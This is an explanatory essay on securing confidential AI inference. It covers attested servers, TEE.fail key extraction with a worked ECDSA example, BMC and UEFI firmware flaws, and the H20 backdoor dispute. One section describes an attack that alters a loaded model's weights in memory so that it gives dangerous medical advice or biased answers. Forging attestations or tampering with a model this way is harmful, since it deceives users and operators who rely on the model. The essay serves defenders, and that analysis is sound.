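Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, at first for features on its Pixel phones. According to Google's technical brief, the phone sets up an encrypted connection to servers that attest to the software they run, and Google's Gemini models run on TPUs in a protected environment. Google also uses relays run by another company to hide users' IP addresses.

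NCC Group, which had earlier reviewed Nitro, assessed the system for Google. It found a timing side channel in the relay that could reveal users' identities under some conditions, which Google considered a low risk. NCC concluded that Google had robustly limited the exposure of user data, unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. The design therefore protects users well against a dishonest Google engineer, but much less against the company itself.

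*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design that is also meant to protect the model's owner. The weights stay encrypted until a small loading program inside the protected area proves what it is and receives the key. Users' prompts also stay encrypted until they reach the protected area. For accelerators without confidential computing, the design puts a protected virtual machine between the accelerator and the rest of the server. The paper is a set of design principles and risks, so outsiders can criticise the design but have no running service to test.

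A lab that rents servers from a cloud company would need to hide both its model weights and its customers' prompts from that company. Apple and Google run their own models in their own data centres, so they have less need to hide the weights from the operator.

Smaller companies sell attested inference to anyone, using NVIDIA's GPU attestation. NEAR AI launched a Mac app in November 2026 that connects coding agents such as Claude Code to its private models. Phala's *Private Inference* offers models from several such services, including Tinfoil, Privatemode and NEAR AI, through one gateway that gives the customer a signed receipt. The market still looks small. Phala handled about 648,000 tokens a day through OpenRouter in mid-November, equivalent to about 1,300 requests of 500 tokens each.

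| Design | Whom it protects from the operator | What outsiders can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user | Software images and some source code |
| Google's Private AI Compute | The user | The technical brief and NCC's report |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs | The user and the model's owner | The paper |
| NEAR AI | The user | Code, dependencies and deployment settings |

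### A correctly attested program that logs prompts

Suppose a provider writes a model server that copies every prompt to a file and sends the file to the provider's office each night. The provider adds the program's hash to a public log and installs the program on genuine hardware. The insurer's computer requests an attestation, finds a valid signature and a matching hash, and sends its letters. The provider then gets a copy of every letter, even though all the checks worked correctly.

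A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is harmless. To check that, somebody has to read the code, compile it and confirm that the result has the attested hash. If the hashes differ, the server may be running different code.

| What the server runs | Does its hash match the log? | What could reveal the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harmless program with secret logging added later | No | The customer's automatic check |
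| A logged program that stores prompts | Yes | Someone who reads the code |
| A logged program that stores prompts if a setting outside the measurement is on | Yes | Someone who checks what the measurement covers |
| A logged program with an exploitable flaw | Yes | A security review, or an attack |

A program's description of itself cannot replace this work. Phala's attestation reports include labels stating the source code's origin, but Phala warns customers that these are "not a trust root". The running program supplies the labels, so a malicious one could point to somebody else's harmless code. Phala also discloses that its gateway has access to unencrypted prompts, so a customer has to inspect the gateway as well as the model server.

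Attested software can also let an administrator in. According to *EnclaveX*, someone with full rights over Kubernetes can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data, even if the machine started from exactly the right software. *EnclaveX* proposes measuring the AI program itself as well as the machine. A separate service, running in its own TEE, releases the decryption keys only to that program, and the operating system can't copy the program's memory. An administrator can still enter the machine but can't get the keys. In tests with a small language model, this extra layer had no measurable effect on speed. Apple's approach is simpler because its servers have no shell for an administrator to open, but it requires control of the whole operating system.

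NEAR AI experienced the case in the last row of the table. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. On 8 November, the intruder was able to run code on one server and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users from another system. The confidential service's software was public, and anyone could have checked which version was running, but that did not stop the attack. NEAR AI now intends to examine its inference software as strictly as the protected area around it.

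The management tools outside the protected area can fail too. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that on 1 June an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud interface to change other people's confidential virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug and reversed the changes. A customer that checked its machine only when the machine first started would have had no reason to check again.

### Objections and the designers' replies

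Publishing the software can help protect users against deliberate logging even if hardly anybody inspects it. Phones compare hashes automatically, and if one researcher finds a logging function in a release, the warning applies to every server with the same hash. Apple also offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on its system. A vendor that wanted to log data would have to publish the code that does so and hope that nobody noticed. Publication protects less well against accidental flaws, as NEAR AI found, because an attacker may be the first to understand a flaw in public code.

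A second objection is that the vendor controls the evidence. Apple makes the servers, certifies their keys, signs the software and runs the log. Like Intel, it could produce a false attestation that customers' devices would accept, without leaving anything unusual in the log. To guard against this, Apple photographs and inspects components before it seals each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. Because the load balancer can't identify users, Apple would also have to deceive people at random, which increases the risk of discovery. I would not expect these measures to stop a determined effort by the whole company. Anyone who steals a genuine attestation key from the hardware could also produce false attestations.

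The third objection concerns abuse. An ordinary provider can search stored prompts for signs that a customer is writing malware or planning fraud. A provider that can't read prompts can instead run a filter inside the protected program, which refuses harmful requests without showing them to staff. The filter works on a request that is harmful by itself, but it is less useful against someone who spreads the work over many innocent-looking requests, because the service keeps no history to compare. This is already a practical problem. In October 2026, NEAR AI launched cybersecurity models with their refusals removed, made them available to every account, and said it enforces limits elsewhere.

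### Who could have prevented the failures

The SGLang developers could have prevented the flaw exploited at NEAR AI, and NEAR AI could have found it by reviewing the software before using it. NEAR AI detected the intruder, installed a fix on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the developers. NEAR AI's customers could not have detected the attack through attestation, because the hash was correct throughout. They can now refuse to send prompts to any server that still attests the old version.

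Customers with an ordinary ZDR promise can't refuse in this way, because they never learn which version a server runs. Only the three breached providers could have kept the intruders out, and only an outside company detected them. OpenRouter's customers can restrict each request to ZDR endpoints and exclude providers that may store data, but both settings rely on the providers' own declarations. Dragos also advises developers to put their own bait credentials in prompts and treat any use of one as a break-in. The insurer could do that for almost nothing, but it would learn of a leak only after someone had read the prompt.

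## Physical attacks on confidential computing: TEE.fail and related work

A confidential server's attestation can be trusted only if the processor keeps its signing key secret. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract this key from a fully updated Intel processor. Someone with the key can present an unprotected computer as a protected one, and automatic attestation checks will accept it.

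### What the researchers did

The processor in a confidential server encrypts data before sending them to the memory modules. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It lets an instrument called a logic analyser record all traffic on the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their set-up was the first to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

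The researchers' device could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels. They worked out which addresses belonged to which memory module, then changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on the module they were monitoring. They also forced data out of the processor's caches and controlled the protected program's timing, so that they knew what it was doing when they recorded. The attacker therefore needs full control of the host's operating system as well as physical access to the hardware. A cloud provider has both, but a burglar normally has only physical access.

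The researchers tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected. On the Intel machine, the researchers recovered the provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign the machine's attestations. Intel's system still rated the machine "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. The key let them sign statements about any software on any computer, both for TDX and for SGX, Intel's older technology that protects a single program.

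AMD's newest processors stop the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, because earlier attacks used that access to infer secrets. A device on the memory bus can still read it, and TEE.fail used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside such a machine.

TEE.fail did not break into an NVIDIA GPU or extract its key. It broke the processor's half of the attestation, and the GPU's half turned out to be worth little without it. Suppose an attacker offers the insurer a confidential GPU server:

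1. The attacker uses the stolen Intel key to sign a statement that a virtual machine has loaded exactly the software the insurer expects.
2. The attacker obtains a genuine report from an H100 in another computer. This works because NVIDIA's reports don't tie a GPU to a particular virtual machine, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article from October 2025, explains.
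3. Both halves pass, so the insurer's key server releases its keys, and the letters arrive at a program with no protection.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, Phala's tool for running containers in confidential virtual machines. A notebook program and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

Two other attacks from 2025 worked on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, the same universities as TEE.fail, and Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

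| Attack | Memory | Cost | Physical access needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | To attach a device that listens to the bus | An SGX signing key in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | To insert a device that redirects memory addresses | Reading and changing SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | To attach a device that listens to the bus | Signing keys for SGX and TDX, and keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

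*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to use software alone to extract the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack first runs unauthorised code on the chip's built-in security processor, then exploits a flaw in the controller of the fuses that store the seed. Milan is an older generation, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the processors in new GPU servers.

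### How an observer learns from encrypted data

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic memory encryption. The processor computes each encrypted value from a key, the memory address and the data, so identical data at the same address produce the same encrypted value while the key stays the same.

Suppose the insurer's program writes each decision on a claim to the same address, and someone watching the bus records 8f, 21, 8f, 8f, 21. The observer can't decrypt these values but can see that the second and fifth claims had the same outcome. If the observer filed the second claim and knows the insurer refused it, the observer can tell that the insurer also refused the fifth and approved the other three.

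A similar method reveals a signing key by recovering the new secret number that the signature scheme, ECDSA, uses for every signature. The program splits that number into short pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from a table. If the secret number is 39, or 100111 in binary, the pieces are 10, 01 and 11, so the program picks entries 2, 1 and 3. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of the table's entries, then matched the values they saw during signing to those entries, which in this example gives them the number 39.

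Anyone who knows the secret number can calculate the private key from one signature:

private key = (s × secret number − h) ÷ r

Here r and s are the two parts of the signature and h comes from the message's hash, so none of them is secret. In a toy version where all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, suppose r = 7, s = 23 and h = 50. Then (23 × 39 − 50) ÷ 7 = 121, which leaves a remainder of 20, the private key. The same formula applies to real keys, which are far too long to guess.

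Better protection for attestation keys would not stop all of these attacks. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an SGX program of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs encrypted contracts, and used it to obtain the network's master key without forging an attestation.

### Why Intel gave up freshness

The first SGX processors, which were made for PCs, did not have this weakness. Their encryption included a counter that changed at every write, so the same data was encrypted differently each time. A tree of counters also let the processor detect when an attacker had put back old data.

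*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a design paper that Intel first published in 2021, explains why the server version dropped the tree. Each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the processor has to fetch the levels from memory to check the data, which slows programs down. The tree also takes up memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel wanted to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. This 2,048-fold increase would have required four more levels. Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access.

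Intel stated in a table in the 2021 paper that the new design gives no protection against a hardware attacker who changes data or puts back old data. The design keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the encrypted version once and cannot watch it change. An interposer records those changes as they happen, so Intel had described this gap four years before TEE.fail.

Some newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode (Intel, 2026). The processor stores a check value of about 28 bits with each small block of memory and verifies it on every read. The value takes up space otherwise used for error correction, so the mode improves security but somewhat reduces reliability. Intel (2025) says the mode can help against attacks like Battering RAM. It doesn't stop TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without changing it.

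The mode probably doesn't detect old data either. The processor calculates the check value from the encrypted data, the address, some status bits and a key, but doesn't use a counter, so an old block should still pass if the attacker also restores its old check value. The security company Fortanix has reported a potential attack on SGX using a device that can replay memory. Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't update the encryption engine in existing processors.

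### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are out of scope. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, and AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. They argue that confidential computing was never guaranteed to resist a device on the memory bus, that data centres keep such devices out, and that the guarantee therefore still holds for customers who use the technology as intended.

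Their account of the promise is accurate, since both companies had published the exclusion years earlier. But the exclusion removes much of the protection customers thought they were buying. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the technology as separating the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it, so that a TEE can keep the cloud provider from seeing the customer's data. The provider has physical access to every server it owns, so excluding physical attacks leaves the customer protected from the provider's software and remote administrators, but not from a provider willing to open the machine.

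Whether guards keep attackers out depends on the data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker there would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live system and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it. An insurer worried about criminals and other tenants can reasonably rely on these protections.

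The guards protect less against a trusted insider, because TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the post. They don't protect against the provider's own management at all. A government that can compel the provider may not need physical access, since the provider controls the network, the hypervisor and the firmware updates around the protected area. The AMD Milan attack shows that an attestation secret can leak without anyone opening a server.

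A neocloud may lease a hall in another company's building, so that the landlord controls entry to the building while the neocloud's staff and repair contractors open the servers. A technician replacing a faulty memory module has a legitimate reason to take almost the same steps as an attacker. The technician would still need control of the operating system, but at a small company one person may have both that control and physical access. Even if the building is well guarded, the insurer needs evidence about who can open the racks and who accompanies them.

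The vendors' argument does not hold on an anonymous GPU marketplace, where the machine's owner controls the operating system, has unlimited time with the hardware and may be the attacker. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks let any machine join from any location if it presents a valid attestation. According to the Ritual engineer's post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other entry controls or added them afterwards.

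Even perfect physical security at a data centre doesn't protect a customer whose data go somewhere else. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and claim to be running in a hyperscaler's data centre. The vendors' argument therefore holds only if customers can also distinguish the attacker's server from one in the data centre.

### Binding a chip to a facility

Ordinary attestation identifies a chip and its software, but not where the chip is or who holds it. The Ritual engineer's post gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so anyone with a TDX server elsewhere could run that firmware and produce an attestation that looks like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft and AWS add their own signatures to attestations from their clouds. When the post appeared, Google had no such signature for its ordinary confidential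 virtual machines, but was reportedly working on a way to tie attestations to its own machines.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes a method that any organisation could use. Each processor has a unique number that appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation records the numbers of its own processors and signs a certificate for each. If the insurer's server has number 7041, the insurer performs the normal attestation, then checks that the provider has signed a certificate for 7041. An attacker who stole a key from processor 9313 can forge a report, but the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to 9313, so the numbers don't match. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel processors.

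Sakurai compares this with five other approaches. One, from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), links the processor to a TPM. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud keeps a shared register of machines and their locations.

| Approach | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's cloud-provider keys | AMD and a registered cloud provider | AMD processors only |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
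| TPM link | The cloud provider | Slower, and exposed to flaws in the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks of each machine |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE, which issues identities to programs | A central server run by the organisation | The customer relies on that server to check the attestation |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Still a prototype |

Intel's scheme could matter most for smaller providers, because any owner could use it without becoming an Intel-approved cloud company. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, sets out a draft format. The tools are at an early stage. The Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced in a forum post a first version that extracts the machine identities an owner would sign.

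These schemes cover the processor and not the GPU, but they would still help against the borrowed GPU report. If the processor's statement is genuine, the insurer can trust the software that checks the GPU. Most of these schemes identify who claims to control a chip but don't measure where it is, unlike the location checks proposed for export control. The customer therefore has to trust the controlling organisation's guards and records. An organisation that sells a server must revoke the server's certificate. One that buys a used Intel server should reset the server's identity, in case a previous owner has extracted the key.

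### Dependence on the signature scheme

Attestation and all these certificates also depend on the assumption that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. TEE.fail stole a key without breaking the signature scheme itself. An attacker who found a practical way to calculate private keys from public ones would not need an interposer, because the certificates contain the public keys. Guards could not stop this attacker, who could also forge the certificates that tie a chip to a facility.

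Intel lists post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, among its measures for hardening firmware. A company can update software to use a new signature scheme, but even new firmware can't change a key that the factory burned into a chip.

### Who can prevent, detect and repair it

Only Intel and AMD can remove the weakness in memory encryption, and doing so would require new processors. Until then, whoever controls the building and the servers is responsible for preventing an attack, and can also inspect the machines for added devices. The insurer can't detect a listening device through attestation, because the device changes nothing that the processor measures.

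Intel or AMD can revoke a leaked key's certificate once someone reports the theft. An organisation that signs its own list of machines can act sooner by removing the affected machine. The insurer can refuse to release its keys to any processor that isn't on its provider's signed list. If a marketplace can't supply such a list, the insurer should assume that the machine's owner can read the letters.

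## Supply chain: the AMI firmware flaw and the dispute over NVIDIA's H20 chip

The insurer can use a provider's signed list to check whose processor it is using. But the server also contains a BMC, network cards and eight GPUs, which reached the provider through a chain of designers, firmware writers, assemblers and resellers. A seller who vouches for one of these parts may mean that it is genuine, that nobody has altered its firmware, or that its maker designed it honestly. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if all three are true, the part can still be unsafe because its engineers made a mistake.

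### A login flaw in firmware that many makers share

The American company AMI sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC, which server makers adapt and install under their own names. According to Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers*, over a dozen makers do this, including HPE, Asus and ASRock, and they supply major cloud companies.

In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw that let attackers skip the login. It had the maximum severity score of 10.0 (The Hacker News, 2025). Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on several models, including HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs.

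Operators send commands to the BMC through Redfish, a standard management interface. MegaRAC accepted some requests without a password if their network address indicated that they came from inside the server. Greenbone, which makes vulnerability scanners, points out that a sender can often fake such an address.

The attacker could send the request over the management network or from the server's own operating system. A previous tenant with administrator rights on a bare-metal server might therefore have reached the BMC without using the provider's management network. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could then control the server remotely, install malware, tamper with firmware or make the motherboard unusable. To read the insurer's letters, the attacker could use the BMC to start the server from a different operating system and search any unencrypted drives.

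SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* compares the flaw to one Eclypsium disclosed in the same firmware in 2023, which also let attackers bypass the login.

### From AMI's fix to the insurer's server

AMI can't update a customer's server directly. It gives corrected code to the server makers, and each maker adapts and tests it for every affected model. The provider then has to install the new firmware, usually with some downtime. A delay at any of these companies leaves the insurer exposed.

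| Date in 2025 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 11 March | AMI published its advisory, with a fix for server makers |
| 18 March | Eclypsium described the flaw publicly |
| 28 March | NetApp, a storage company, issued a notice for its own customers |
| 25 June | CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were using |
| 16 July | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to act |

MITRE's *CVE-2024-54085* includes the NetApp notice in its references, and NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives both CISA dates. CISA told agencies to apply the maker's fix, or to stop using the product if none was available. The flaw was the first in a BMC to be added to CISA's list. CISA added it 99 days after Eclypsium disclosed it, which was ample time for an attacker to study it.

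Eclypsium found about 1,000 potentially vulnerable servers on the public internet. That figure excludes servers that an attacker could reach only from inside a company's network or from the server itself, so it is a poor measure of the risk from a previous tenant.

In August 2026, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented a wider scan covering BMCs from all makers. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported that Moore found more than 86,000 BMCs on the public internet, 54% of them with at least one critical flaw. As many as 75,000 still had a weakness from 2013 that helps attackers crack administrators' passwords. On internal networks, nearly 29% of 126,761 BMCs had a critical flaw. Moore also disclosed more than a dozen new flaws, including a group in the login procedure that affected products from HPE and Supermicro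 as well as NVIDIA systems based on OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to MegaRAC.

Only AMI could have prevented the login flaw. The provider could have limited the damage by isolating the BMCs and blocking access from the tenant's operating system. The provider also has to find out whether anyone broke in before the update, because an intruder's firmware could report the fix as installed without installing it. The insurer can ask which BMC firmware version its server runs, but on a rented server it may have to trust the provider's answer.

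### Supermicro's checks on new firmware

A BMC should reject new firmware unless the maker has signed it. In January 2025, Supermicro, a major maker of GPU servers, fixed a flaw in this check that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. The security company Binarly reported in September 2025 that attackers could still bypass the check. It disclosed two more flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, and found that attackers could also use the second to bypass the BMC's hardware root of trust.

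The weakness was that the BMC relied on a map inside the firmware file it was checking to determine which regions to hash. If the genuine program belonged in region 1, an attacker could move it to region 9, put a malicious program in region 1, and change the map so that the BMC hashed region 9. The hash and signature would match, but the BMC would run the malicious program.

An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to use the flaws, which limits who could do so. But malicious firmware installed this way could remain after the attacker lost that access, even after the server passed to a new tenant. Supermicro said it knew of no attacks that used the flaws. Supermicro had to fix the check, and providers had to install the fix. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have special hardware that can check firmware from outside the BMC, which many smaller providers can't do.

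### An unowned component in the start-up code

Server makers also share the code that starts the main processors. Most build it from EDK II, an open-source project. On 22 October 2026, the group that maintains EDK II disclosed a flaw in the part that loads an operating system over the network, and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces the flaw to April 2008.

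An attacker who can reach a server while it boots over the network can send oversized error messages that overflow a fixed-size area of memory and reliably crash the machine. An attacker who also knows the exact firmware version can run code before the operating system loads. Researchers in Google's laboratory used this to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

Companies often use network start-up to reinstall many servers at once. A GPU cloud may do this between tenants, so the cleaning meant to protect the insurer could expose the server to an attacker on the same network. An attacker could also learn the firmware version more easily in a large fleet of identical servers, since one tenant's server may run the same version as the next tenant's.

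Google found the AMI firmware flaw in May with a system based on its Gemini models. In early September, an internal Anthropic model found it independently by reading the code and wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked. An attacker with a similar model might have found it too. Keeping a flaw secret gives makers time to prepare updates, but this works less well if several AI systems can find the same flaw within months.

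The networking package that contained the flaw had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026, the EDK II project had ranked it its most urgent unmaintained package. The server makers that shipped the code could have paid someone to maintain it. By December the corrected code existed, but makers were still releasing the firmware updates one model at a time.

### Changing a model from beneath the operating system

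In October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated what an attacker with this kind of access could do to an AI model by altering its weights in memory after it had loaded. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack could take less than a minute without the user noticing.

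According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attacker needs access to the server's DPU or BMC, and certain protections have to be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the server's memory. This is possible because devices such as network cards can exchange data with memory directly, without the operating system copying it.

A small change to the weights can matter because a model chooses its words by comparing scores. Suppose it scores "see a doctor" at 2 and "stay at home" at 1. With only these two choices, the usual formula gives:

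probability of "see a doctor" = e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 73%

If altered weights raise the score for "stay at home" to 3, the probability of "see a doctor" falls to 27%. The model still writes fluent answers, and most answers on other subjects might not change. An attacker could first test the change on a private copy of an open-weight model, such as the one the insurer downloaded.

Ordinary checks can miss this attack. A hash taken when the model loads shows that the file was correct then, but does not cover later changes in memory. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the model that was checked and the one producing answers (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). Security software on the server may also miss the change, because it watches programs in the operating system and the DPU is a separate computer. Garland (2026),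 in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, describes the attack as invisible to "traditional security controls".

Attackers have other ways in besides the DPU. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Geller also quotes a warning from Eclypsium's report that an attacker could bias a coding model towards weak security checks or unsafe software libraries. The damage would spread to every program built with the model's code, and repairing the model would not remove it from those programs.

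NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this route. One standard protection is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach. Confidential computing should also block a compromised DPU. Eclypsium answered that protections work only if operators configure them properly. The two positions are compatible, and the practical risk depends on how many providers leave the protections off, which a laboratory demonstration can't measure.

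Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells firmware and hardware checks to AI cloud companies. It also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025. NVIDIA had products to promote too, and announced a new security platform at about the same time. However, Kalaycı reports that CNN asked two independent hardware experts to review the work, and both found it credible.

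The provider could prevent the attack by turning on the memory protections and checking the firmware of the DPU and BMC. The insurer can check for crude changes with little effort by keeping a fixed set of test questions, turning off random variation in the answers, and comparing the results with those from a copy of the model on another machine. A change aimed at one unusual kind of claim could still go undetected. Reloading the model from a verified file would remove the altered weights, but the intruder would still have access.

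### China's accusation against the H20

All these attacks begin with a mistake or an outsider. In 2025, China's government raised a different possibility, that NVIDIA had deliberately designed its H20 chip so that the company could control it.

The H20 is a less powerful GPU that NVIDIA designed to sell in China under US export limits. The US government stopped those sales in April 2025 by requiring licences, then indicated in July that it would grant them. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the risk of a "backdoor", meaning a hidden way to access or control the chip.

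As evidence, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature. It published no test results, suspicious code or examples of anyone using such a feature. In August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster argued that a hardware backdoor could shut the chip down remotely, but the account did not show that the H20 had one.

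NVIDIA denied the accusation. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote on 5 August that its GPUs had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never should have them. Reber argued that criminals and hostile states could use any hidden control once they discovered it. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It gave officials a way to decrypt messages, and researchers soon found weaknesses in it.

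The public evidence for a backdoor is weak because it concerns what American politicians wanted and what engineers could build, not what the H20 contains. China also had an economic reason to discourage purchases of the chip, since it wanted companies to buy domestic ones. But NVIDIA had a reason to deny a backdoor, with billions of dollars in sales at stake, and its denial can't prove that a closed design contains no hidden function.

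NVIDIA also openly acknowledges some power over its GPUs. It can revoke the certificates that confidential computing relies on, and customers' key servers would then reject the affected GPUs. Ordinary calculations would continue, so this is much weaker than a kill switch. NVIDIA also signs firmware updates and could add new functions through them, although buyers can decline to install them.

### What a buyer could test for

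Buyers can test most effectively for backdoors that need to communicate. A GPU like the H20 has no network connection of its own, so any message to or from outside must pass through the server. A buyer could run the server on an isolated network, record everything it tries to send, and check whether the GPU keeps working for months without outside contact. Attempts to reach an unknown address would be evidence worth publishing.

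Isolation can't rule out a hidden function that activates only on a certain date or when a certain pattern appears in the data. Suppose a GPU shuts down when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a buyer who tried a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. The buyer would also have to know which of the GPU's inputs to test.

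A laboratory could take a few chips apart and photograph their circuits layer by layer. This destroys the chips, and the pictures are hard to interpret without NVIDIA's design files. The findings also apply to the rest of the shipment only if the other chips are identical. An independent review of the design and firmware would provide better evidence. If someone found a remote switch in the hardware, a buyer could only isolate or replace the chips it had, and only NVIDIA could remove the switch from future chips.

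### Should chips report where they are?

The American proposals that alarmed China's regulator included the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to tell the government if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill would not require a remote shutdown feature, but it would require officials to study further security mechanisms. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

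NVIDIA announced its own location-checking software in December 2025. It lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, beginning with the Blackwell generation. The software estimates a GPU's location partly from the time messages take to travel between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA said it only collects information and can't control the GPU. Installation is optional, so a smuggler can avoid the location check by not installing the software.

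The method relies on a physical limit. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter sold a GPU to a company in Kuala Lumpur. A server there sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU signs it and returns it in 5 milliseconds. The GPU must be within 500 km of the server, which rules out China. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the GPU could be up to 3,000 km away, so the test can't rule out southern China. The owner can't make the GPU seem closer than it is, because the signal can't be sped up and delaying the answer only makes the GPU seem farther away. The GPU must sign the number itself, because otherwise a nearby computer could answer for it.

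Supporters of location checks argue that governments can't inspect enough data centres in person. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Inspectors could at least use failed responses to location checks to decide where to look first.

The main objection is that a compulsory check adds code and a communication channel that attackers could exploit. It could also hurt sales, since foreign buyers may fear that a location check will become a remote shutdown. China's regulator cited the American proposal when raising this concern. The check also could not distinguish a smuggler who disconnects the GPU from a legitimate customer with an isolated network.

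A location check is much less dangerous than a kill switch, because the chip only has to sign a number. Opponents have a stronger case against giving anyone a way to change how the chip works. If NVIDIA published the code and the customer controlled when the check ran, outsiders could confirm that it did nothing else. But a check that the customer can turn off is weak against smuggling, so the law would also need a rule for when a chip doesn't respond.

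The insurer might even want such a check to confirm that its letters are in the country where the provider promised to keep them. But the timing would not show which building the GPU is in or who can open the rack.

### Counterfeit and diverted accelerators

A counterfeit accelerator is sold under a false label. It might be an older GPU or a damaged one that someone has repaired badly. A diverted accelerator is genuine but has gone to a buyer or country the seller did not authorise. Osborne warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels, and the GPU shortage gives buyers a reason to try unfamiliar resellers.

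A device certificate should expose a simple counterfeit, because a relabelled older chip doesn't have an H100's private key and would fail attestation. The test works less well for a used H100 sold as new, because its key and certificate are still valid.

Diverted GPUs pass the test for the same reason. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs. Its workers replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand, but the chips were genuine. A customer who rented one might get correct results and a valid attestation, but the provider could have trouble getting repairs or updates from NVIDIA.

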